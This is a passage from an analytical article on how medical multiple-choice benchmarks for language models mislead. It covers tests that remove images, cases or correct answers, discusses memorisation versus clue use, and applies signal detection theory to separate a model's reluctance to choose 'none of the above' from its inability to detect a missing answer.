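| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

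The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images.

Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that the text alone is enough to answer most JAMA questions, so even a model that uses the findings should show only a small drop on JAMA without the image. The 175 selected questions are a better test. They have five options, so guessing would score 20%, but four of the five models scored between 34% and 38% without the image. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which was the most appropriate response.

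The prompts told models to reply only with one of the options, so a model that followed them couldn't say that the image was missing. GPT-5's 37.7% therefore shows that it could guess better than chance, but not that it believed it was looking at an image. The raw scores also understate how much the image mattered. Corrected for guessing as before, but with five options, GPT-5 scores 0.58 with the image and 0.22 without it. It kept 57% of its raw accuracy but only 38% of its accuracy above chance.

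Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave models more freedom to object. They asked questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images or adding extra instructions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions of the kind that benchmark testers often add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The test prompt may therefore cause some of the models' failures to report that an image is missing.

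On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues calculated this by dividing the raw score without images by the raw score with them, so the figure includes lucky guesses, and random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used blank images as a control, and also genuine images of the right kind that didn't belong to the question. Training stopped the model from inventing findings for blank images, but the model still invented them for some of the mismatched ones. It also began to reject some valid images, which a test using only blank images would not detect.

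Gu and colleagues also took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. However, GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, so it was often using the image. They also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

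### What the options give away

A more drastic test removes everything except the answer options. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct one of four options 35.6% of the time without seeing the question, or 0.14 after correction for guessing. On medical ethics questions, it scored 46.8%. Regardless of the case, an option that mentions informed consent is probably right, and one that withholds information from the patient is probably wrong.

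An option's length can also be a clue to the correct answer. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) studied Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Always choosing the longest option scored 34.6%, while the best model setup scored 94.8%. They found no clear link between surface features like length and the models' correct answers. Such clues fall far short of explaining the best setup's score.

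Clues can also lie in how the options relate to one another. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options in the 175 image questions with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly chance, once all four wrong options had been replaced. The result fits two explanations of how the original options had helped. Question writers may choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the answer tends to be the option that has most in common with the others. Alternatively, the model may have seen the questions before, and when the text says only "What is the diagnosis?", the options may be all that lets it recognise them.

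Nananukul and Kejriwal instead kept the case and hid the options, which lowered mean accuracy by the 31 points mentioned earlier. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell the least, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and that of the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Part of the fall comes from questions that make little sense without options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar. But mean accuracy also fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, where most questions describe a patient.

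Memory is unlikely to explain all the help that options give. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a similar drop, from 76.9% to 57.0% on average, and included a private set of dermatology cases that models had presumably not seen. On those cases, GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 94.9% to 60.6%.

### Memory, clues or a sensible guess

When a model scores above chance without the case, it may have memorized the question, used clues in the wording or the options, or made a sensible guess from how common each disease is.

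In Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test, a model may work out the hidden question from its options instead of remembering it. The heparin options list doses in "units" and mention bioavailability, which suggests a dosing question about one of a few drugs. Even the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed 9.3% of the questions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, Claude judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. This check is weak because the reconstruction prompt had asked for a minimal question with no invented patient details.

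Their other checks are more informative. They gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest, with and without naming the dataset. Naming it should have helped a model that had memorised the text to continue word for word, but the overlap with the real ending was almost the same either way (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale). Near-verbatim endings were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the dataset and 4 when it didn't. The link between reconstructing a question and answering it correctly disappears when different models are compared on the same question, so it probably reflects how easy the question is. These checks don't rule out that a model learned an answer without learning the question's exact wording.

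Newly written questions are the best control for memory. The Spanish exams come close, since the models came out in 2025, before anyone took the exams. A score of 94.8% on them is good evidence that a model can do well without having seen the questions. But new questions can contain the same clues as old ones. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On separate test questions, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't seen the test questions. But it trained on questions from the same source, so the result shows that the clues exist but doesn't measure how far other models rely on them.

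Sensible guessing is harder to separate from the use of clues. A physician who had to answer without seeing the X-ray would name a common finding, and would beat chance if common findings were often correct. That is fine unless the physician claims to have seen the finding on the film. Diseases may also appear at different rates in exams than in clinics, because exam writers like unusual ones. A model that has learned which diseases exam writers favour therefore guesses well on the exam but may guess badly about a patient.

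Correcting for chance doesn't settle this, because it assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often. A tougher baseline is the best score anyone can get without the case, such as by choosing the longest option or training a model on the options alone. The answer-changing pairs from the previous section are better still, if both versions have the same options in the same order. With the vignette deleted, the two versions become identical, so a model that always answers the same input the same way can get at most one of them right. Scoring a pair as correct only when both answers are right removes the advantage of clues in the options and of knowing which diseases are common.

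Adding an "insufficient information" option tests instead whether the model recognises that it would be guessing, provided that choosing this option is scored as correct. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) deletes the vignette, adds such an option and scores it this way. Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" in the questions without images, but still credited only the original answer. Scores for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini rose by 5 to 9 points, about what removing one plausible wrong option might be expected to add. They describe the gain as consistent across all models, but o3's score fell by 3 points. It may sometimes have chosen "Unknown", which was arguably right but was marked wrong.

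An "insufficient information" option also has to be true. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaces the correct answer in 500 exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" but leaves the questions intact. The questions still contain enough information to determine the answer, so a model that works it out and finds it missing has no true option to choose.

Scores also depend on how the prompt describes the missing material. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when the prompt implied there was one. Screening questions for giveaways by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some of them. The intact questions also need the "insufficient information" option, since a model that always chose it would pass every test in which the case was missing.

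## Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers"

The NOTA substitution, which replaced "1,500 units" with "None of the other answers" in the heparin question, takes little work. A script can apply it to thousands of questions without anyone having to invent a finding, and the new answer key follows from the old one if the remaining options are wrong.

Researchers had tried versions of this replacement well before anyone ran it on MedQA. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) replaced the last option of each question in a general exam with "none of the above" and found that models chose it too rarely. *Med-HALT* (2023) replaced the correct answers to medical questions in a similar way, as one of several tests for hallucination (confidently invented content). *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found large drops in accuracy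 after the same replacement and proposed the explanation in its title. The argument that a drop shows a lack of reasoning comes mainly from two 2025 papers.

### An answer with nothing to remember

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) argue in *None of the Others* that a model that has seen a question before may have learned to associate its wording with the answer's. After the substitution, that association no longer leads to the correct option, which shares no words or concepts with the question. The model has to reject every other option to conclude that "none" is right. They add that exam writers often include such an option but seldom make it the correct one, so a model that relies on association should avoid it and could score below chance.

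They made the edit on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public set covering 57 subjects from high school to professional level, and on 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Professional translators had translated each set so that every question was available in English and Spanish. A script removed questions with options such as "all of the above", because the substitution would make them nonsensical. They told the models to answer with only the letter.

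All 16 models in the results table lost accuracy. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.86 to 0.40. The gap between them grew from 3 points on the original questions to 25 on the edited ones, so the edited questions show a difference between the models that is hard to see in their original scores.

The drop in *percentage points* is the score before the replacement minus the score after, which is 24 for o3-mini and 46 for Claude. The *relative drop* is that difference divided by the score before, which is 27% for o3-mini and 53% for Claude. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report relative drops, and their average of 57% on MMLU corresponds to about 36 points.

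Neither measure allows for guessing. The last column below does, by giving the share of each model's accuracy above 25% that the edit removed:

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Drop, points | Relative drop (%) | Above-chance accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 12 | 17 | 26 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 24 | 27 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 29 | 11 | 28 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 26 | 31 | 44 |
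| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 46 | 53 | 75 |

Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had the smallest drop of all 16 models in percentage points and the third smallest in relative terms. It looks robust only because its accuracy was already low. Several other models finished far below chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, fell from 66% to 9%, which means it was avoiding "none" rather than just failing to work out the answer.

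The drop in scores varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On a scale corrected for guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, o3-mini went from 0.99 to 0.96 on high school mathematics and stayed at 0.98 on the mathematics part of the private exam in English. It fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on that exam's literature questions and from 0.67 to 0.11 on MMLU's public relations questions.

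A model that can calculate an answer can check whether its result is among the options. In literature or public relations, it more often has to judge each option, and one wrong option that seems acceptable is enough to make it answer incorrectly. It might also be relying on remembered associations in those subjects, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. But they suggest that the size of the drop depends heavily on whether the model could answer the question without the options.

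Medicine falls between the two. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored above 0.9 before the edit. Afterwards, o3-mini scored 0.82 and Claude scored 0.24. A dosing question like the heparin one is close to mathematics, while "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?" is closer to public relations. The same model would therefore probably show a smaller drop on a medical test set with many dosing questions.

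### Sixty-eight questions from MedQA

Bedi and colleagues made this edit to 100 clinical questions sampled from MedQA, then had a clinician check whether "None of the other answers" was now correct. The clinician accepted 68 of the questions. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of these, in which a newborn has an inward-turning foot of a kind that usually straightens without treatment. The original answer was "Reassurance".

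Six models answered all 68 questions in both versions. Unlike Sánchez Salido's team, the researchers prompted every model to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1, from 92.65% to 83.82% (8.82 points), and most for Llama 3.3 70B, from 80.88% to 42.65% (38.24 points). The two models trained specifically for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points even though they also wrote out their steps.

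The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025 on models that were current then, so the scores are a poor guide to how a model in use in late 2026 would do. People still use the argument based on them, though, which is that the substitution doesn't change the patient or the medicine, so the question calls for the same clinical reasoning as before. A model that truly reasons should therefore score the same on both versions. All six models scored lower on the changed version, which suggests that they rely at least partly on pattern matching.

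The claim that the reasoning stays the same is the weak step, because the task changes even though the patient does not. In the original question, a model can find the right answer by comparing the options, without deciding whether the best one is good enough to be correct. Once the right answer is gone, the best remaining option is wrong, and a model that still only compares options will choose it.

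*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* proposes this explanation. A model could compare each option carefully with the patient's findings, score very well on MedQA, and still fail the edited version. Its failure wouldn't be pattern matching, because it would be using the findings. The paper also describes ways to check, including presenting each option separately as a true-or-false question. Another is to let the model mark any number of options as correct, which shows whether it chose the wrong option as correct or only as the nearest one available.

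The clinician's review points to the same difficulty. Sánchez Salido and colleagues say that the other options are all wrong by design, yet the clinician did not accept "none" as the answer in 32 of 100 questions. Bedi and colleagues don't give the reasons, but a likely one is that many MedQA questions ask for the *most* likely diagnosis or the *best* next step, and the second-best step may be reasonable when the best one isn't listed. Some of the 68 questions that passed probably also have a second-best option that another clinician would defend.

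Memorisation can also help a model on the edited question, as well as hurt it. A model that had memorised 1,500 units as the answer to the heparin question could find that number missing and choose "None of the other answers" without doing the multiplication. The edit catches a model that relies on a vague sense of which option looks right, but it may miss one that has memorised the exact answer, which is the kind of memorisation that worries people most about public exams.

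The study also has no human comparison. Physicians who are used to picking the best available answer might lose accuracy too, and *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports parallel patterns in people and models on questions of this type. Without a human score, we can't tell how much of a 26-point drop is specific to models. The study does seem to show that these models were much worse at recognising that the correct answer was missing than at picking it when it was there. We can't tell from the scores whether this happened because the models ignored the findings in the case.

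### Which model lost how much?

The paper's text and table disagree about the size of the drop for three of the six models. Both identify the models by number, and the methods section lists their names. In the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (model 3) answered 18 fewer questions correctly, Gemini 2.0 Flash (model 4) 23 fewer and GPT-4o (model 5) 25 fewer. The text gives those drops as 23, 25 and 18, respectively.

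| Correct before, of 68 | Correct after | Drop, points | Relative drop (%) | Model by the table's numbering | Model by the text's numbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 57 | 8.8 | 10 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 65 | 54 | 16.2 | 17 | o3-mini | o3-mini |
| 60 | 42 | 26.5 | 30 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| 63 | 40 | 33.8 | 37 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 58 | 33 | 36.8 | 43 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
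| 55 | 29 | 38.2 | 47 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |

The table's subtractions would work out under either set of names, so they don't show whether the table or the text is right. The table lists the models in order of increasing drop, so somebody may have sorted the rows and then renumbered them from 1 to 6, in which case the text would be right. The MMLU results slightly support this, because GPT-4o lost much less there than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the evidence is weak because the questions and prompts were different.

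Press reports give different figures for GPT-4o's drop. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives 36.8 points, as in the table, while Dolan gives a little over 25, as in the text.

The wording of the results caused another mistake. The text calls the losses "relative accuracy drops", though they are in percentage points, and says that 6 of 68 questions "were incorrect" for DeepSeek-R1, though 6 is the net loss in correct answers between the two versions. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* repeated the error, reporting 6 wrong answers for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Llama 3.3. The models actually got 11 and 39 of the edited questions wrong, respectively.

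The confidence intervals are odd too. The methods section describes a bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions, each of which draws 68 questions at random from the 68, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the drop. The spread of the results shows how much the drop varies. Every drop calculated this way is a whole number of questions divided by 68. But the published interval for DeepSeek-R1 runs from 2.70 to 18.92 points, which is 2/74 to 14/74, and neither limit is a multiple of 1/68. All twelve limits in the table are likewise multiples of 1/74 and not of 1/68.

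The intervals therefore seem to come from a set of 74 questions, perhaps an earlier version of the test set, although the paper doesn't mention one. Every reported drop is also below the middle of its interval. For o3-mini, the drop is 16.2 points and the middle is 20.3. This could be because the six extra questions in the larger set were especially hard for the models after the edit, but that is a guess. A note under the table attributes the intervals to the McNemar test, a significance test for paired answers, whereas the methods section describes a bootstrap.

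There appears to be no published correction or letter raising these points. These points don't undermine the main result, since four of the models answered at least 18 fewer of the 68 questions correctly under either numbering. They do matter for DeepSeek-R1, which had a net loss of only six correct answers. Whether that drop is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. It would be wise to cite the range of drops and leave out the figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o.

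### Larger drops on Polish exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on a much larger scale, using 38,431 five-option questions. The questions come from Poland's final exams for medical and dental graduates, including English versions of both, and from the specialist exams for physicians and dentists, laboratory diagnosticians and pharmacists.

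In the paper's headline result, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, dropped by 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Those figures combine the effect of the NOTA substitution with the effects of two other changes. In one, the model has to pick out every true statement from a list, and in the other, every correct option. Both count a partly right answer as wrong.

A separate table gives the results for the substitution alone. Qwen3.5-122B lost between 29 and 38 points on each of the seven exams, with a simple average of 35 on the Polish exams and 31 on the English ones. For this model, then, the substitution did slightly more damage than the headline suggests. Most of the others did worse:

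| Model | Medical final, Polish (%) | Medical final, English (%) | Specialist exam for physicians and dentists, Polish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3 → 52.8 | 89.0 → 57.0 | 74.2 → 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 85.8 → 48.1 | 85.6 → 44.7 | 70.0 → 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4 → 12.6 | 82.6 → 14.1 | 60.9 → 8.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 75.7 → 10.2 | 76.4 → 14.5 | 54.0 → 7.3 |
| MediPhi | 33.5 → 61.0 | 63.5 → 20.1 | 30.2 → 58.6 |

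Llama 3.3 70B was also tested in the MedQA study, which allows a rough comparison. After the substitution, its score fell from 81% to 43% on the MedQA questions, a drop of 38 points, and from 83% to 14% on the English questions from the Polish medical final, a drop of 68 points.

Differences in how the researchers collected answers probably explain much of the gap. In the MedQA study, Llama wrote out its reasoning first. Lasik and colleagues told models to respond only with the answer and, where the software allowed it, restricted the output to the permitted symbols, so the models could not write through the options one by one. Writing out those steps should help when a model has to reject every option.

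Settings such as the instruction and output restrictions can greatly affect scores even on unedited exams. Meditron3-70B averaged 16.8% on these exams with an older instruction that included a sample answer, and 55.8% with the new instruction and restricted output.

The choice of questions may also have made the Polish test harder. The researchers sorted questions with a script that searched for certain phrases, and they acknowledge that it misses some cases. No clinician checked whether "none of the other answers" was correct after the substitution. Questions that suited both the substitution and an open-ended format went to the open-ended group. This should have removed many of the questions that a model could answer without the options, and the substitution is fairest on those questions.

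The paper's example shows that some fair questions remained. The question describes exactly where an elderly man's hernia protrudes through the groin wall and asks what type it is. When the correct option, direct inguinal hernia, is removed, the anatomy still rules out femoral hernia and the other named types, so "none of the answers is correct" is sound. The correct letter is C in both versions, so a model could also get this question right by remembering the letter.

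MediPhi, a small medical model, is the only one that improved. Its accuracy rose on all five Polish-language exams, by more than 20 points on most of them, but fell sharply on the two English ones. Lasik and colleagues attribute the rise to an excessive preference for the "none" option in Polish. The edited set can't penalise that preference because "none" is the right answer to every question, so a model that always chose it without reading the case would score 100%. The original questions can't penalise it either, since "none" isn't among their options.

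### Does a larger drop mean more memory?

If models answer the original questions partly from memory, removing the remembered answer should lower their scores most on questions they have seen. Sánchez Salido and colleagues compared their two exams, each in its original language. The average relative drop was 56.9% on MMLU, which is public, and 49.8% on the private exam. They take the difference as a sign that models had seen MMLU questions in training and were recalling the answers.

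The difference is in the expected direction but has other possible causes. MMLU covers 57 subjects up to professional level, while the private exam covers 11 at university entrance level, and o3-mini's results show that the subject makes a large difference. The private exam's score before the edit also comes from all 1,003 questions, while its score after the edit comes from the 950 where the substitution was possible. Nearly all the psychology questions already had "None of the other answers" as a fourth option. The researchers removed it before making the edit, which left three options and made a lucky guess more likely.

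Translation gives a cleaner comparison, because only the language of the questions changes. A model is less likely to have seen the translated version, so if memory drives the drop, accuracy should fall less in translation. The paper's abstract reports larger drops in the original language, but its averages show slightly larger drops in translation. On MMLU, the drop was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. The gap on MMLU comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1-70B, which lost 17% in English and 39% in Spanish. Without that model, the drops in the two languages are practically equal, so translation provides no evidence that memory drives them.

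The Polish exams allow another check, which isn't in the paper. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 editions of two exams. For the medical final, a language model classified 169 of the 194 pages they found as containing the same question or an equivalent one, and 36 as also containing the correct answer. For the specialist exam for physicians and dentists, they found no page with both a question and its answer.

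If remembered answers caused the drop, it should be larger on the medical final. Qwen3.5-122B dropped 35.5 points on the medical final and 35.1 on the specialist exam, but the relative drop was larger on the specialist exam (47% against 40%). The search covered only one edition of each exam and the top result for each question, so a model's training data may have included the specialist answers from another source. The specialist exam is also harder, which could hide a small effect of memory.

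The researchers also tried to measure exposure directly, with a quiz in which a model has to identify a question's original wording among several altered versions. The estimates were low, but they were not significantly lower for the 2026 exams, whose questions could not have leaked into training, than for the 2015 and 2020 exams. The quiz may not be sensitive enough to measure exposure reliably.

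These comparisons give little support to the idea that models fail the edited questions because they had memorised the originals. They do not rule out pattern matching in the wider sense, because the types of case are just as familiar in a private exam or a translation.

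## Telling reluctance to choose "none" from failure to reason

A model that picks a wrong option after a NOTA substitution may have detected that the right answer was missing and still selected something that looked like an answer, or it may not have detected the change at all. The wrong letter is the same in both cases, so a drop in accuracy mixes reluctance to choose "none" with failure to recognize that "none" is right. Adding one extra version of each question largely separates the two.

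### Why "none" is harder to choose

Exams give a model little practice at choosing "none". Sánchez Salido and colleagues pointed out that it is seldom the correct answer. It is also seldom offered, and *None of the Above, Less of the Right* found it among the options in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 2.5%.

The substitution also makes the question harder. When "1,500 units" is in the list, a model that calculates 1,500 finds its result among the options, which supports even a shaky calculation. After the substitution, the model has to reject 3,000, 6,000 and 30 based only on its own calculation.

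If a question asks for the best option and that option is removed, the second-best can become defensible, as with the "next step" questions in MedQA. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* gives the example of an embryology question that asks what an unborn animal is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, the natural choice is "an embryo", the stage just before. The researchers left such questions out of their test.

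Lack of practice is probably not the whole explanation. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* included worked examples in some prompts where "none" was the right answer, but all the models except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still consistently failed to choose it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Students lose marks too

People find these questions harder too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* cites exam research by DiBattista and colleagues, in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none" was the correct answer. Most models' scores fell by more in the MedQA study by Bedi and colleagues, but the exams and test-takers differ too much for a close comparison.

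Few examiners would conclude from a 20-point drop in scores that the students had been matching patterns. A student with partial knowledge can often recognise the right answer without being able to rule out every alternative. The paper also mentions a parallel in eyewitness research, where witnesses tend to pick somebody from a line-up even when they should pick nobody.

The same researchers tested 28 models on MMLU questions and had them reason step by step. When "none" replaced the correct option, accuracy fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "none" replaced a randomly chosen wrong option, scores stayed close to the originals and the models kept almost the same ranking. So models lose much more accuracy when "none of the above" is the right answer than when it is merely in the list.

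The researchers conclude that models lack the ability to evaluate and reject all the options. They may be right, but a model that has this ability and is reluctant to choose "none" would produce the same two results.

### Adding the version where "none" is wrong

The extra version replaces a wrong option with "none." In the heparin question, "None of the other answers" replaces "6,000 units," and the correct answer, "1,500 units," stays in the list. A model that chooses "none" in this version has rejected the correct answer.

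The two versions give two rates. *Missing-answer recall* is how often the model chooses "none" when no substantive option is correct. The *false-NOTA rate* is how often it chooses "none" when a substantive option is correct. A model that always answers "none" scores 100% on both.

"None" should take the same position in both versions, for instance always last, or a preference for certain positions will look like a preference for "none". The wrong option that "none" replaces in the second version should be chosen at random, because removing a wrong option makes the question a little easier, especially if it was the most tempting one. Accuracy alone is not enough for that version, because it counts a false "none" and a wrong dose as the same error.

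### Splitting ability from willingness

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, turns the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of willingness. It assumes that each question gives the model some evidence that the right answer is missing, and that the strength of this evidence varies across questions along a bell curve. When the answer is missing, the whole curve shifts toward stronger evidence. The model chooses "none" whenever the evidence passes a fixed threshold.

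Let *H* be the missing-answer recall and *F* the false-NOTA rate. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(2.3%) is about −2. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two curves. It is 0 for a model that chooses "none" equally often whether or not the correct answer is among the options. The bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 for a model that makes both kinds of error equally often, and positive for a model that is reluctant to choose "none".

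Suppose two models both choose "none" on half of the questions where it is right. One has a false-NOTA rate of 1%, which gives a *d*′ of 2.3, and the other has a rate of 20%, which gives a *d*′ of 0.8. A NOTA substitution alone would give them the same score.

A check from outside medicine shows that this happens with real models. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of what someone in a conversation believes, wants and feels, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. To make "none" correct, they replaced the description with one that contradicted it. In case a confused model was choosing "none" by default, they also added that option to the original questions, where one continuation did fit.

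On the counselling dialogues, Mistral Nemo, a small model, chose "none" on 73% of the questions where "none" was correct, and GPT-5 did so on only 62%. But Mistral Nemo also chose "none" on 9% of the questions where it was incorrect, while GPT-5 did so on 0 of 100. The formula for *d*′ is undefined when a rate is exactly 0, so the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of "none" answers and 1 to each total number of questions. With that correction, *d*′ is about 1.9 for Mistral Nemo and 2.9 for GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was better at telling the two kinds of question apart despite its lower recall.

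A high *d*′ doesn't mean a model can answer the questions, though. Mistral 24B had a *d*′ of about 3.4 on the same dialogues but picked the right continuation on only 6% of the original questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The contradictory descriptions were meant to be obviously false, so a model could reject all four continuations there and still be unable to pick the right one in the original questions. Something similar could happen in a medical test if the remaining options were so far-fetched that anyone would reject them.

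The two measures also help test claims that training has fixed the problem. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, training a small Llama model on questions with a "none" option raised its accuracy where "none" was right from 28.5% to 57.7%, but its accuracy where "none" was a wrong option fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Since its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, most of that loss probably came from choosing "none" wrongly. The paper doesn't give the false-NOTA rates, but if they rose from, say, 2% to 11%, *d*′ would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.4. In that case, the training would have made the model more likely to choose "none" but no better at distinguishing questions where "none" was right from those where it was wrong.

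### GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA

The best medical data for this calculation come from MetaMedQA, which Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. It has 1,373 questions, most of them in the style of the US licensing exam. Every question has four substantive options, then "None of the above", then "I don't know or cannot answer". Some are MedQA questions with changes that leave no substantive option correct. Others are malformed or concern a fictional organ. A substantive option is correct on 1,096 questions, "none" on 115 and "I don't know" on 162, including the 100 about the fictional organ.

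Because "none" appears on every question, its presence is no clue that the correct answer was removed. In an ordinary NOTA substitution, "none" appears only on the edited questions.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on the whole set in September 2026 without telling it that some questions had no answer. It got 94.6% of the 1,096 answerable questions right and chose "none" on 85 (73.9%) of the 115 where that was correct. In the earlier study by Griot and colleagues, which used different prompts, GPT-4o got 46.1% of the same 115 right.

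These headline figures are enough for a lower limit on GPT-6 Sol's sensitivity. It was wrong on 5.4% of the answerable questions, so its false-NOTA rate can't be higher than that:

*d*′ ≥ *z*(73.9%) − *z*(5.4%) = 0.64 + 1.61 = 2.25

The supplement allows an exact figure. GPT-6 Sol chose "none" 138 times in all. In 85 cases it was right, and in 30 the official answer was "I don't know". That leaves 23 false choices among the 1,096 answerable questions, a rate of 2.1%, which raises *d*′ to 2.67. The same calculation works for the study's other two setups:

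| Model | Chose "none" when right (of 115) | Chose "none" when wrong (of 1,096) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 85 (73.9%) | 23 (2.1%) | 2.67 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 80 (69.6%) | 31 (2.8%) | 2.42 | 0.70 |
| Jev | 62 (53.9%) | 32 (2.9%) | 1.99 | 0.90 |

Jev, the main subject of the study, is a model that assigns probabilities to the listed options and writes no text.

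All three were reluctant to choose "none". Reasoning seems to have made GPT-6 Sol slightly better at spotting a missing answer but no more willing to choose "none", though recall differed by only five questions. With only 115 questions, the uncertainty in recall alone means the first *d*′ could be anywhere between about 2.4 and 2.9.

If GPT-6 Sol had the same sensitivity but no bias against "none", it would choose "none" on about 91% of the questions where "none" was right and 9% of those where it was wrong. So reluctance could account for 17 of the 26 percentage points it lost on the 115 questions, and failing to tell when "none" was right could account for the other 9.

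However, removing the bias would lower the model's score on this set, because the model would gain about 20 correct answers on the 115 questions and lose about 76 on the 1,096. Some reluctance is sensible when "none" is right on roughly one question in ten, and more would be sensible on ordinary exams, where it is right even less often. A test made up entirely of NOTA substitutions penalises this reluctance, even though it helps the model on other tests.

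The calculation compares two different sets of questions, the 115 and the 1,096, so one set may be harder for reasons unrelated to a missing answer. The control described above would remove this weakness. The results also don't show whether GPT-6 Sol could have answered the 115 in their original form. If it couldn't have answered some of them, it had no way to detect that the correct answer was missing.

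GPT-6 Sol did much worse when the question itself had a false premise. On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, it chose a substantive answer 63 times, "none" 28 times and "I don't know" 9 times. A model that works out a diagnosis can see that it is missing from the list, but when the organ doesn't exist, the model has to question the premise without any prompt from the list.

### What a warning changes

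Telling a model that the answer may be missing can have a large effect on its choices. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that GPT-4o chose "I don't know" on 3.7% of the MetaMedQA questions where that was correct, and on 44–52% when Griot and colleagues warned it that some questions might be unanswerable. The warning presumably added no medical knowledge, so the low score without it was probably due at least partly to reluctance to choose that option.

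*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* used a warning throughout its version of the NOTA substitution. The prompt said that one option indicated that the answer was not listed or that there was too little information, and told the model to choose it if appropriate. The main test had 100 MedQA questions, and there were larger checks on 300 MedQA questions and on 200 from MedMCQA, another public medical set, with shorter questions. The last three columns give the share of edited questions on which each model committed to a wrong option:

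| Model | Correct before the edit, 100 MedQA (%) | Wrong option, 100 MedQA (%) | Wrong option, 300 MedQA (%) | Wrong option, 200 MedMCQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 18 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 12 | 14.3 | 40.5 |
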